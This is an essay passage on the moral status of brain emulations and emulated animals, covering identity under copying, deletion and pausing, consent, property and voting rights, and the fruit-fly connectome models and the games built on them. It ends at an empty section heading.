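### The no-relevant-difference argument

Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) works with several of these grounds. It concerns artificial beings that reason as humans do and have a human capacity for joy and suffering.

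1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them that justifies this.
2. There could be artificial beings that do not differ from humans in any relevant way.
3. So there could be artificial beings that deserve about as much moral consideration as humans.

The first premise is hard to reject, because without it ethics would be arbitrary. People rely on the same idea when they argue that skin colour or place of birth cannot lower anyone's moral status. Most objections are therefore to the second premise, and they depend on which differences count as relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties matter directly, so what a being is made of matters only if it affects how the being thinks, feels or relates to others.

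They argue that Ann's rights do not depend on what her brain is made of. If surgeons replaced a damaged part of it with an artificial part that contributed exactly the same to her psychology, she would not lose any rights, just as she would not lose any by getting an artificial leg. Surgeons could repeat this until no natural parts were left, and she would still have all her rights. But the argument assumes that the new parts preserve her consciousness, which Chalmers and his critics disagree about.

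Schwitzgebel and Garza reject the argument that an artificial being has weaker claims because its makers gave it its existence. They imagine a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to run. Its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare the owner to a couple who raise a son happily until his ninth birthday, then painlessly kill him so that they can afford a boat. The couple could not excuse the killing by saying that they would never have had a child if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen.

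Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that makers owe more to the beings they create than to strangers, because they chose to create those beings and shaped their lives. This seems right for emulations, whose makers would choose their simulated bodies and surroundings. It is less clear how long the duty lasts, because an emulation might run for centuries, far longer than parents normally have to support their children. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that a maker might fulfil the duty by giving the new being a fair chance of a satisfactory life on its own.

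Being easy to copy may make more difference. They reply to this objection that engineers could create artificial beings as unique and fragile as people. This saves the argument, which is only about possible beings, but does not help an emulation that anyone with access could duplicate. They grant that if one being splits into five and someone kills one of the five ten minutes later, this seems less of a tragedy than the death of a being that never split. But that is because less is lost. The victim's moral status may be the same as anyone's, and burning one of five emulations would hurt it as much as if it were the only one.

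### An emulation that feels nothing

Searle could accept the whole argument and still deny that anyone could wrong Ann's emulation. Schwitzgebel and Garza count consciousness as a psychological property, so if the emulation lacks it, the emulation differs from Ann in a relevant way. They point out that even Searle and Penrose allowed that some artificial being could be conscious. That supports the second premise, which needs only one possible case, but the case need not be an emulation on a digital computer.

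An unconscious emulation might still have claims on people if rational agency is enough by itself. Ben's emulation weighs reasons, keeps promises and changes its mind. Immanuel Kant thought people deserve respect because they can act for reasons, and someone in his tradition might say that the emulation deserves respect too. One objection is that a chess program also has an aim, and nobody thinks it wrong to switch it off in the middle of a game. Unlike the program, the emulation can ask whether its aim is worth pursuing. But if it feels nothing, it will not be disappointed when someone stops it, and it is hard to see how thinking about its aims could make it a victim.

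Many people who base moral status on agency avoid this problem by also requiring consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong attribute to Kantians and others the principle that beings capable of *conscious* practical deliberation have equal rights. They also mention that some philosophers think nothing, including a human being, is conscious in the relevant sense. If those philosophers are right and people still matter, moral status cannot require consciousness and must rest on something else. This argument does not help someone who thinks that Ann is conscious and her emulation is not.

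We will probably have to decide how to treat emulations without knowing which of these views is true. Bostrom describes two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas. One hears what may be knocking. The other asks whether it could have been the wind and, when the first says it could, tells him to start. Bostrom thinks that people who create digital minds should take precautions because they too might harm someone, especially when the precautions are easy to take. He adds that even beings without sentience might have some claims on us.

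Precautions are harder to justify when they require a large sacrifice from someone else. Suppose a firefighter can save either a night watchman or a server running three emulations that have no backups. If she thinks the emulations are 30 per cent likely to be conscious, they count as 0.9 of a person on average, and she should save the watchman. At 40 per cent they count as 1.2, and she should save the server. Few people would want the watchman's life to depend on a number that nobody knows how to estimate. Telling her to err on the side of caution does not help because, as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, she still needs to know which mistake to be most cautious about.

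### Pausing, deleting and restoring

Suppose Ann's emulation is conscious and engineers start it on Monday. They might pause it on Friday and restart it a year later. They might instead start two copies on Monday, put them in different surroundings, and delete one on Friday. Or the program might crash on Friday, and the engineers might restart it from Monday's file. Whether or not the emulation is Ann, theories of personal identity disagree about what it would lose in each case.

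| View of identity | Pausing for a year | Deleting one of two copies | Restoring Monday's backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | A year with her friends | One of two people dies, though Parfit might say that little is lost beyond her memories since Monday | Her memories since Monday |
| Continuity of hardware | A year with her friends, if the same machine restarts | One of two people dies | Her life, if the backup runs on a new machine |
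| Closest continuer | A year with her friends | One of two people dies | Her memories since Monday, if no other copy continues her as closely |
| Soul | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |

The organism account does not apply to emulations because an emulation is not an animal, so its supporters would need another theory of what keeps an emulation in existence. Someone who thinks survival requires an unbroken stream of consciousness might count even pausing an emulation as its death, but would then have to consider whether general anaesthesia also ends a person's existence.

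For a follower of Parfit, deleting a copy is much like restoring a backup. In both cases, the emulation that exists on Friday can expect a later person to remember its life up to Monday but not the four days since. If restoring a backup is no worse than taking a pill that erases recent memories, deletion may be no worse for the deleted copy. But deletion also leaves one person instead of two, and so fewer total years of life ahead. The comparison also weakens the longer the copies live apart. After ten years, one of them may have a new career and a husband the other has never met, and deleting her would take away nearly as much as killing anyone else.

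A backup that has never run is different because it has had no experiences and made no plans of its own. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) imagines someone who makes copies of herself before a dangerous climb, comes home safely and finds them an expensive nuisance. He asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither. If the copies have never run, destroying them looks more like deciding not to have a child.

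Pausing seems the mildest of the three, but a company could use it to avoid the rules against the other two. If it paused an emulation and never restarted it, it could truthfully say that it had deleted nobody. Even a short pause is a loss to an emulation who did not agree to it, since her mother might die before she wakes.

### A thousand runs of the same painful hour

Suppose someone runs Ann's emulation through the same hour of severe toothache 1,000 times in a row. Each run starts in the same state and receives the same inputs, so the runs are exactly alike, and none includes any memory of the others. It is unclear whether this amounts to 1,000 hours of pain or one.

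Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers whether two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication, or share one, which he calls Unification. He defends Duplication, partly because Unification would mean that copying a brain in agony adds no pain.

He supports this by arguing that if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, random processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Every possible pain would then exist whatever anyone did, and because Unification counts identical experiences only once, nobody could ever cause more pain. He also thinks Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. Suppose the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a small fraction of observers will mistakenly get a reading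 of 3.1, and a reading of 2.7 is good evidence only because such mistakes are rare. Under Unification, the correct readings count as only a few distinct experiences, so the mistaken ones are just as common.

These arguments rely on a claim about cosmology, but Unification is odd even without it. Under Unification, whether it hurt to prick a finger would depend on whether somebody in a distant galaxy had already felt exactly the same thing. A defender could answer that this only seems odd because people think of experiences as located in brains. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines two duplicates exchanging parts bit by bit until they have in effect changed places, and draws the even stranger conclusion that one person was in both bodies all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two streams of experience throughout, however we describe the exchange.

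Adrian Kent's *Replication Ethics* separates the number of experiences from their value. In its thought experiment, N people, all aged 21, are dying, and there is just time to scan their brains. Engineers can give each person one emulated life, or give one of them, Alice, the same life N times. The lives would all be equally good, and nobody outside the computer would ever observe them. If every run has the same value, the two options have equal total value, and running Alice's life N times is better because it needs only one scan.

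Kent finds this hard to accept and describes two alternatives. *Replication futility* is the view that repeating Alice's life adds nothing. *Replication inferiority* is the weaker view that N runs of her life are worth less than N different lives. Someone can hold either view while agreeing with Bostrom that each run is a separate experience, so Bostrom's argument for Duplication does not settle how much the runs matter.

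The views give very different totals for the toothache. Replication inferiority does not specify how quickly value falls with each additional run, so the table uses an illustrative rate in which the second run counts half as much as the first, the third counts a third as much as the first, and so on.

| View | What 1,000 runs add up to | What the last run adds |
|---|---|---|
| Every run counts | 1,000 hours of pain | 1 hour |
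| Later runs count for less | About 7.5 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| Only the first run counts | 1 hour | Nothing |

Kent's reasons apply better to good lives than to pain. He thinks a universe with a billion different people is more interesting than one with a billion identical Alices, and that it may be unfair to give Alice N lives and Bob none. But spreading pain among different people does not make it better. So a person could consistently accept replication inferiority for happy lives and still count each run of a painful hour separately.

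Small differences between runs cause a further problem for Unification. If a single point in Ann's visual field is a slightly different shade in each run, the experiences are no longer identical, and the total jumps from one hour to 1,000. Kent argues that such tiny differences cannot matter much, and that anyone who discounts identical lives should also discount nearly identical ones. However, it is hard to say how similar two lives must be before they are discounted. Kent warns that people could use a measure of similarity to dehumanise groups they dislike, and suggests that any sensible measure should treat all present human lives as entirely distinct.

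The runs can also be hard to count. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* discusses the view that copies cannot matter morally because their number is not well defined. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire of a computer lengthways and sliding insulation between the halves. He argues that one mind becomes two when the halves can no longer affect each other, because each could then respond to different inputs. If the insulation leaks at random, he thinks the number of experiences may lie between one and two, such as 1.78.

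In a later talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson asks whether a computer would create three minds if it ran an emulation three times and took the majority result to catch errors. By Bostrom's test, it would if the three runs stayed separate for long enough, but not if the computer compared them after every elementary operation, because no separate part would then be complex enough to have an experience. If Bostrom is right, an engineer's choice of how to correct errors could triple the amount of pain.

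### Aaronson's proposal about unique minds

Aaronson suggests a rule for deletion that avoids the question of whether an emulation is conscious. He opposes irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except possibly by their owner. Destroying them is worse if they were valuable, took a long time to create or are hard to replace. Deleting the last copy of an emulation should therefore count as murder, but if another copy exists, deleting one is at worst like damaging property.

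The proposal also gives a reason why killing a human might be worse than deleting an emulation. Quantum mechanics rules out making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If brains amplify tiny quantum events enough to affect what people do, it may be impossible to copy a person well enough to predict her behaviour, even statistically. Every human would then be irreplaceable in a way that digital emulations are not. Aaronson calls it an open scientific question whether brains work this way, and he is sceptical of the wider theory of freedom that he builds on the idea.

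Courts could apply his rule without first solving the problem of consciousness, but it treats murder mainly as a loss to people other than the victim. He says that deleting the last copy of an emulation deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience, just as murdering a human would. But a hermit whom nobody will ever meet has as much right to live as a famous scientist, and the victim usually loses the most from a murder.

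The rule also doesn't cover cruelty. Someone who tortures a backed-up emulation and then restores it from the backup destroys almost nothing except the memory of the torture. If emulations can suffer, another principle has to forbid this.

Simultaneous deletions are awkward for Aaronson's view too. Suppose two strangers each delete one of the last two copies of Ann's emulation at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. Each deletes a copy that has a duplicate, but together they leave none. Aaronson could say that they share responsibility. It is still strange that whether one stranger has done something like murder depends on what the other does in another building at the same moment.

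Uniqueness is more plausible as one consideration among several. It explains why losing a copy that split off ten minutes ago seems less serious than losing the only one, and why the difference shrinks as the copies build up separate memories.

### What the original can agree to

Ann can consent to having her brain scanned, but it is harder to see how she could consent to what happens afterwards, because the emulation will be the one living with the consequences.

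Suppose Ann signs a contract that says her emulation will work for ten years to pay for the scan. The emulation wakes up remembering that it signed. If it is Ann, it made the promise, but courts do not enforce every promise people make about their own future, and a promise to work without any right to leave looks like slavery. If it is somebody else, its memory of signing is misleading. It made no promise, and Ann had no right to sell its labour, just as she would have no right to sell her sister's.

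Copying adds a difficulty even for people who think that Ann survives as her emulation. Suppose an emulation agrees to split in two, with one copy doing a dangerous job and the other staying at home. Both copies remember agreeing, but the one given the dangerous job may have assumed it would be the one at home, and may now refuse. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that planned splitting could affect who should take on risky tasks. But the agreement seems a weak reason to force a person to do the job once she knows which copy she is.

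IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* proposes that a committee could consent on behalf of a "mindclone", a digital version of someone's mind, provided that it put the new being's interests first. Parents make this kind of decision for a newborn. The committee could refuse a scan that was likely to produce a damaged or frightened emulation. But unlike a newborn, a successful emulation would wake as an adult who could speak for herself, and from then on people should ask her, not the committee, what she wants.

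Ann's wishes would still be useful evidence. If she was horrified by the idea of waking up as software, her emulation would probably be too. An emulation also needs a way to withdraw other than deletion. For example, it could have the right to stop work, move to another machine, or ask for a pause on terms it chooses.

### Living on someone else's hardware

An emulation that knows its rights may still be unable to protect them. Sandberg warned in 2014 that anyone with access to the system could erase an emulation, change its mental states or copy it illegally without its knowledge. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports that he was also concerned about whether an emulation would have a right to live in real time. The owner of the hardware could cut an emulation off from everyone it knew by slowing it down, without deleting anything. To an emulation running at a hundredth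 of normal speed, a five-minute phone call would seem to last three seconds.

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) adapts a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is extremely vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, only he can supply it, and he is free to withhold it. She is less vulnerable if she needs it less, other people could supply it, or he is less free to refuse. An emulation would be extremely vulnerable to a company that was its only source of electricity and was free to cut the power at any time. Small children are in a similar position but grow out of it, whereas an emulation might stay in it for its whole life, with the mind of an adult.

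Chomanski uses a story about a genie to ask whether anyone should create such a being. The genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but a device in the child's body would let Balthasar change its personality or kill it by remote control. He could accept if everyone always acted justly, but should refuse if everyone enjoyed cruelty. Chomanski concludes that in the real world the answer depends on how well institutions prevent people from abusing their power.

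Chomanski doubts that a single authority would protect emulations well. Interest groups could gain control of a system that licensed people to make emulations, and there is little solid evidence that review boards for human research protect participants effectively. Sandberg suggested that emulations should own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, but Chomanski objects that the officials enforcing this would be as imperfect as everybody else. He prefers a competitive system in which emulations would earn money, pay agencies to protect them, and be free to switch agencies if dissatisfied. They might also choose their citizenship, so that governments had to compete for their taxes.

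Competition among protection agencies would help with part of the problem, since an emulation who can leave her agency is less dependent on it. But she can leave only if the company running her hardware releases her data, and the company could pause her before she complained. To prevent this, her agency would need a right to inspect the hardware, and someone would have to enforce that right. The agency might also side with the company if the company paid it more than she could.

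Emulations with little money would be the least protected. An employer who can copy one good worker a thousand times has little reason to hire Ann's emulation, and competition from copies could push wages down to the cost of electricity. Chomanski calls his proposals schematic. They would work better if the law first gave every emulation a right to move and enough money to do so.

He also notes that people who survive emulation could make their own arrangements by signing a contract with an agency while they still had a body. Someone who expected the emulation to be another person could do the same for its sake, as parents do when they choose a guardian.

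### Two claimants to one life

After Ann's harmless scan, two people remember buying her house, borrowing the money for it and marrying her husband. The simplest rule would leave everything with the human Ann, because her body signed the documents and has existed throughout. But the emulation would then start life owning nothing, despite remembering owning a house, and its makers would have to provide for it.

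Dividing the property would be kinder to the emulation but would let people take from others by copying themselves. If Ann and her brother own a house in equal shares, copying herself should not give the two Anns two-thirds of it. Similarly, if both Anns owe the whole of her loan, the bank gains a second debtor without giving anything in return. If the loan passes to the emulation instead, Ann can escape any debt by making a copy.

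Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an artificial being that splits into a million on 1 November. Each collects unemployment benefit and votes the next day, and on 3 November they merge back into one being, which keeps the million payments. Human emulations might not be able to merge, but Ann's emulation could still make a thousand copies of itself the night before an election. Giving the copies a single shared vote would prevent the fraud. Keeping that rule for ever would be unjust, because after twenty years apart the copies could disagree about politics as much as any other group of people. A waiting period before each copy gets its own vote, like the ones many countries require before citizenship, might be a reasonable compromise.

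Family relationships are harder to divide than money. Ann's husband agreed to marry one person, and it would be odd if a scan could give him a second wife without his consent. But the emulation may love him as much as Ann does, and it will grieve if he rejects it. It will also remember putting the children to bed. A court could treat it as a stranger, a relative with visiting rights, or another parent. In an ordinary custody case, the judge would ask what was best for the children, who might want to see both Ann and the emulation.

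## Emulated animals and incomplete emulations

Engineers will almost certainly emulate mice before they emulate people, and they will probably also make human emulations that are too badly damaged to speak. Neither kind could tell a court what it wanted, as a working emulation of a person could. So people will have to decide how to treat emulations long before anyone argues about whether a person's emulation owns that person's property.

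### Why animals and failures come first

At the 2023 workshop near Oxford, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome stressed that researchers should experiment on simpler brains before more complex ones, according to the Foresight Institute. One of the workshop's eight projects was called "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads". If the median guesses in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey are right, people will run emulated mice for about sixty years before they can talk to a human emulation.

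Failed versions will also come before successful ones. An engineer estimating thousands of unknown quantities in a brain model will run many combinations and keep the best match. Carboncopies counts the ethics of discarding the imperfect versions among the key issues in emulation. If a nearly correct mouse emulation can suffer, a slightly worse one may too, and it may have spent its whole short existence in something like a seizure.

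The same could happen with people. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg expects that flawed early scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". Researchers might not be allowed to switch them off, and he is unsure whether they could store one and try to make a better version. Depending on the theory of identity, repairing the stored file and restarting it may count as treating a patient, while building a new emulation from the original scan may count as replacing her.

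Suppose Ben's scan loses the brain areas he needs for speech but keeps those he needs for pain. His emulation could be in agony but produce only meaningless output, which the engineers might treat as a bug. Doctors have made a similar mistake with newborns. Weir's *What It's Like To Be A Worm* explains that surgeons commonly operated on them without anaesthesia before the 1980s, partly because they assumed that newborns felt no meaningful pain. Practice changed in 1987, after mothers campaigned and researchers found signs of pain such as sharp rises in stress hormones. Engineers would have fewer clues with a damaged emulation, because it would have no stress hormones unless somebody had modelled them.

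The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, compares the first conscious machines to infants with severe mental impairments. He writes that they would have all kinds of deficits and would feel them, but nobody would represent them on an ethics committee.

In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom holds that people have a moral reason not to start a process that will hurt someone created later, so engineers cannot excuse themselves by saying that nobody existed to be harmed when they started the program. He also thinks it is generally wrong to create someone who can be expected to have a life not worth living. That principle is hard to apply to a first attempt, because nobody will know the odds of a bad result until somebody has tried.

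### The virtual mouse's tail

Sandberg, who trained as a computational neuroscientist, started thinking about these problems when he turned off his computer one evening and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided he had not killed anything that mattered, because the network was simpler than the chemical networks inside the bacteria he crushed walking across the floor. But he thought a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

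In his 2014 paper, *Ethics of brain emulations*, he considers someone who pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. If it is cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, he writes, the same cruel impulse is present here. This is a point about the person doing the pinching, and it would hold even if the mouse felt nothing. Whether anyone wrongs the mouse needs a separate argument, which runs roughly as follows:

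1. An emulated mouse might be able to suffer.
2. People will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and there is no easy way to prove it.
3. Treating the mouse as sentient when it is not wastes some effort, but treating it as unfeeling when it is sentient could cause a great deal of pain.
4. So researchers should assume that it may well have the same level of consciousness and sentience as a real mouse, and treat it accordingly.

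The abstract of Sandberg's paper describes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should act as though an emulated mouse might be conscious. The principle does not claim that the mouse is conscious.

He suggests that researchers give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave the pain system out of the model. In a talk at Oxford, summarised in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), he added that an experiment too painful for a biological animal may also be too painful for an emulation, and called for a "virtual lab animal ethics". Pain relief could be easier in software than in a living animal, because a programmer can block a neuron's output without causing side effects elsewhere in the body. But an emulated mouse without a pain system cannot be used to test painkillers, and it could still be frightened, hungry or short of breath.

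Sandberg thinks the way to learn whether software can suffer may be to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is in pain. This is less useful than he hopes, because an emulation could copy human reports of pain without feeling any. Even if he is right, researchers will have run mouse emulations, which may suffer, before they can ask a human one.

### Whether the principle protects too much

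Gizmodo quotes Sandberg as saying that it might be best to assume an emulated system could have the same mental processes as "what you're trying to emulate". Taken literally, this makes protection depend on what the programmer intends, so a student who tries to emulate a mouse with twelve simulated neurons would have to treat the result as a mouse. The principle needs a condition about what the model actually reproduces. Sandberg's comparison with bacteria suggests that he would accept one. Complexity alone is a poor test, since a weather model is also complex.

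The principle could also harm real animals. One reason to build virtual mice is to replace biological ones in experiments. If the rules make virtual mice just as difficult to use, laboratories may stay with real mice, which almost everyone agrees can suffer. Sandberg could answer that treating virtual mice like real ones would still allow experiments on them. Researchers are already allowed to hurt real mice if they have a good enough reason and limit the pain, and limiting pain should be easy in software.

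The principle may also protect too little. An emulation whose inhibitory neurons don't work properly might be in constant pain that no healthy mouse feels. Comparing it with a healthy mouse would then underestimate the danger, so researchers should also look for signs of distress caused by errors in the model.

Enforcement is harder for animals than for people, and Chomanski discusses the two separately. Emulated people might be able to choose among competing protection agencies, but an emulated mouse could not sign a contract or complain about its agency, so humans would have to act for it.

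### Birch's precautionary approach

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a more selective kind of caution. He calls a system a *sentience candidate* if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is enough to work out what might harm it and which precautions would help. If the evidence falls short of this but the system still merits further study, it is an *investigation priority*. For sentience candidates, he wants informed panels of ordinary citizens to discuss which precautions would be proportionate to the risk.

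Birch's approach has already influenced the treatment of animals. He led a review of the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government in 2021. Weir reports that the United Kingdom has since recognised these animals as sentient, so ministers must consider their welfare, and that this has led to a ban on boiling crabs and lobsters alive. The ban addresses a particular harm without requiring anyone to treat a lobster like a person.

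Birch and Sandberg would probably agree about a very accurate mouse emulation, but they approach an unfinished one differently. Sandberg starts from the animal engineers are trying to copy, whereas Birch looks for evidence about the system itself. Birch's approach avoids placing restrictions on a student who simulates twelve neurons, but thousands of faulty mouse emulations might suffer while people wait for evidence. Birch tries to prevent this by arguing that regulation of artificial sentience should run ahead of the technology and consider where it could credibly lead. He counts emulating animal brains as one possible route to artificial sentience.

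He also regards insects as sentience candidates, so an emulated fly should worry him if it reproduces whatever makes real flies candidates. It therefore matters what existing fly models contain.

### From a wiring diagram to a running model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a map of the adult fruit fly's brain into a computer program. The map records the connections among 127,400 neurons and the number of synapses in each connection. The researchers labelled each neuron as excitatory (making its targets more likely to fire) or inhibitory (making them less likely to), based on earlier software predictions of which chemical it releases.

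They modelled every neuron in the same simple way. Its voltage, v, drifts towards a resting value when nothing happens. Incoming signals push it up or down, and if it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. In the equations, g is the combined effect of recent input:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

When neuron j fires, the g of each neuron i connected to it changes by

w = W × s × n,

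where n is the number of synapses from j to i, and s is +1 if j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5. These values came from earlier research on flies and are the same for all 127,400 neurons.

The researchers fitted only W, the strength of a single synapse. They set it at 0.275 millivolts so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at roughly 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

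The equations imply that one spike from a neuron raises the voltage of a resting target neuron by at most about 0.043 millivolts for each synapse between them, because the input fades before the voltage can fully respond. The target needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so a single spike can make it fire only if the two neurons share at least about 162 synapses. With fewer synapses, it needs several spikes close together.

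Every neuron in the model has a normal firing rate of zero, so nothing happens until some are stimulated. When the sugar neurons were stimulated to fire 10 times a second, 45 neurons responded. At 200 times a second, 455 did, less than 0.4 per cent of the brain. Each experiment consisted of 30 runs of one simulated second, and each run took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

### What the reported accuracy measured

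Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 per cent agreed with their experiments. Many of these predictions were about whether activating each of 106 types of neuron would make MN9 fire. The researchers used light to activate the same neurons in live flies and watched whether the proboscis segment moved. It moved for 10 of the 11 types predicted to make MN9 fire, and for 4 of the 95 predicted not to.

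The model got 101 of 106 predictions right, or 95 per cent, which may be the source of the "95 percent accuracy" that Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports for the fly's motor behaviour. But only 14 types of neuron moved the segment, so a model that always predicted "no movement" would have been right 92 times, or 87 per cent of the time. Excluding the screen, the researchers put the model's accuracy at 84 per cent.

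Two other results are more impressive than the headline figure, and they show that the wiring contains a lot of information about how a fly feeds. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation when the strengths were correct. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons previously thought to attract flies to food would make flies less willing to feed, and experiments on live flies confirmed this.

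The researchers tested which neurons respond to a taste or a touch and which of them drive a movement. They did not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate and were not trying to reproduce everything a fly does. When they stimulated the model's bitter-sensing neurons, MN9 fired less, as it should. This is good evidence about the feeding circuit but very weak evidence that anything disliked the taste.

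### The fly in a virtual body

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, was based on a 2024 paper by Shiu, the company's head of engineering. The connection to a simulated body was new, and the company had not released the code for it. Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years.

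Michael Andregg, chief executive of Eon Systems, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to the rebuttal *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". Andregg also admitted, in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, that the team could not trace the actual motor neurons, because nobody had scanned the fly's body. Instead, they connected the virtual body to brain activity they associated with particular movements.

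Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said that the fly was "a copy of a biological brain" and not a program that had learned to imitate one. But The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon joined the parts and made the fly walk using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network connected to the body in this way might also make it walk.

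Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington showed that realistic walking is weak evidence that a simulation reproduces an animal's brain. They connected a virtual fly's body to a simulation of a roundworm's nervous system, which has only about 300 neurons. The body sent sensory signals to the worm's network, and a separate artificial network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The resulting "digital sphinx" could walk like a fly without a simulation of any part of a fly's brain.

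Eon's fly may still have gained something from its wiring, but to show this, Eon needs to compare it with a fly whose brain has the wrong connections, as Shiu and colleagues did with MN9. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly was "not a full blown copy", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Sandberg's principle is also hard to apply to the sphinx, because it is unclear whether to compare it with a worm or a fly. The sphinx should get whatever protection a worm deserves if its wiring matters most, or whatever a fly deserves if its behaviour does, although it learned its movements from a training program.

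According to Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading?*, Eon believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious. If so, it should expect a perfect simulation of a mouse brain to be conscious too, and it should decide how to treat an imperfect one before making it.

### The flies that play Doom

On 3 September 2026, Google Research, the Janelia Research Campus and other partners released a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. The nerve cord does a similar job to the human spinal cord, so programmers can now connect a simulated brain to a body through more of the fly's own wiring. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, software engineers had used the map to play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64 by the following Monday.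 Other people used it to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, trade cryptocurrency or put a virtual fly on their computer desktop.

The Doom project included a form of punishment. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, explains that the project's creator, Alex Wormuth, fed each frame of the game into the fly's virtual sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to control the player. Whenever the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine-releasing cells as a signal to avoid whatever had just happened. Geekweek's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty* adds that the program also stimulated the fly's dopamine system when the fly killed an enemy. The fly had killed one enemy, and Wormuth doubted that it understood what it was supposed to do. Another programmer gave a virtual fly a fear mechanism.

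Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, has "a nagging feeling of wrongness" about the games, although he thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient and does not want people to stop. If Sandberg is right about the cruel impulse, tormenting a virtual animal could be wrong even if the animal feels nothing, which might explain Webb's unease.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied to the excitement in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), saying that nobody has uploaded a fly, that virtual fly brains are not conscious and that nobody is torturing them. He examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most lacked a working loop from sensation through the brain to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for example, had trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a flexible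 learning program on top of the fly's wiring, or used training to alter how the wiring behaved, so the original brain contributed little to the result.

These points are strong evidence that nobody has uploaded a fly. They support the claim about consciousness less directly, because a program could in principle feel something without resembling a fly. But resemblance to a fly was the only special reason to suspect that these programs feel anything, and without it they are no more worrying than other game-playing software of similar size.

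### What the wiring leaves out

A map of connections shows how many synapses join two neurons but, as Mineault points out, not how strong each synapse is, how quickly it acts or what electrical properties each neuron has. Some signals do not pass through synapses. Shiu and colleagues list many of the resulting gaps in their own model.

| Missing or simplified | In a living fly | In the 2024 model |
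|---|---|---|
| Neuropeptides | Chemical signals that can travel long distances and affect neurons without a synapse | Absent |
| Dopamine, serotonin and octopamine | Change how other neurons respond | The neurons that release them simply excite their targets |
| Gap junctions | Direct electrical links between neurons | Absent, because the images do not show them |
| Background activity | Many neurons fire without a stimulus, so inhibition can quieten them | Every neuron is silent until something excites it |
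| Internal state | Hunger and thirst change how a fly responds to food and water | Absent |
| Differences between cells | Neurons vary in shape and receptors, and some do not produce spikes | Every neuron follows the same equations |
| Learning | Experience can change the strength of a connection | The strengths never change |

The researchers traced some of the model's errors to these gaps. A type of neuron called Usnea strongly affects feeding in live flies but had little effect in the model. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This suggests that Usnea works partly through chemical signals that a wiring diagram does not show. Studies of roundworms have also found that wiring alone poorly predicts how neural activity spreads.

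These gaps also matter morally. Hunger, fear and distress probably depend on chemical signals that act on many neurons at once. A model that leaves out these signals might reproduce the reflex that pulls an animal away from harm without reproducing whatever makes the harm feel bad. The omission also affects what the punishment in Doom could amount to, because in a model like Shiu and colleagues', stimulating a dopamine neuron would only excite the neurons it connects to, unless the programmer added a rule for learning from it.

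### What evidence should raise concern

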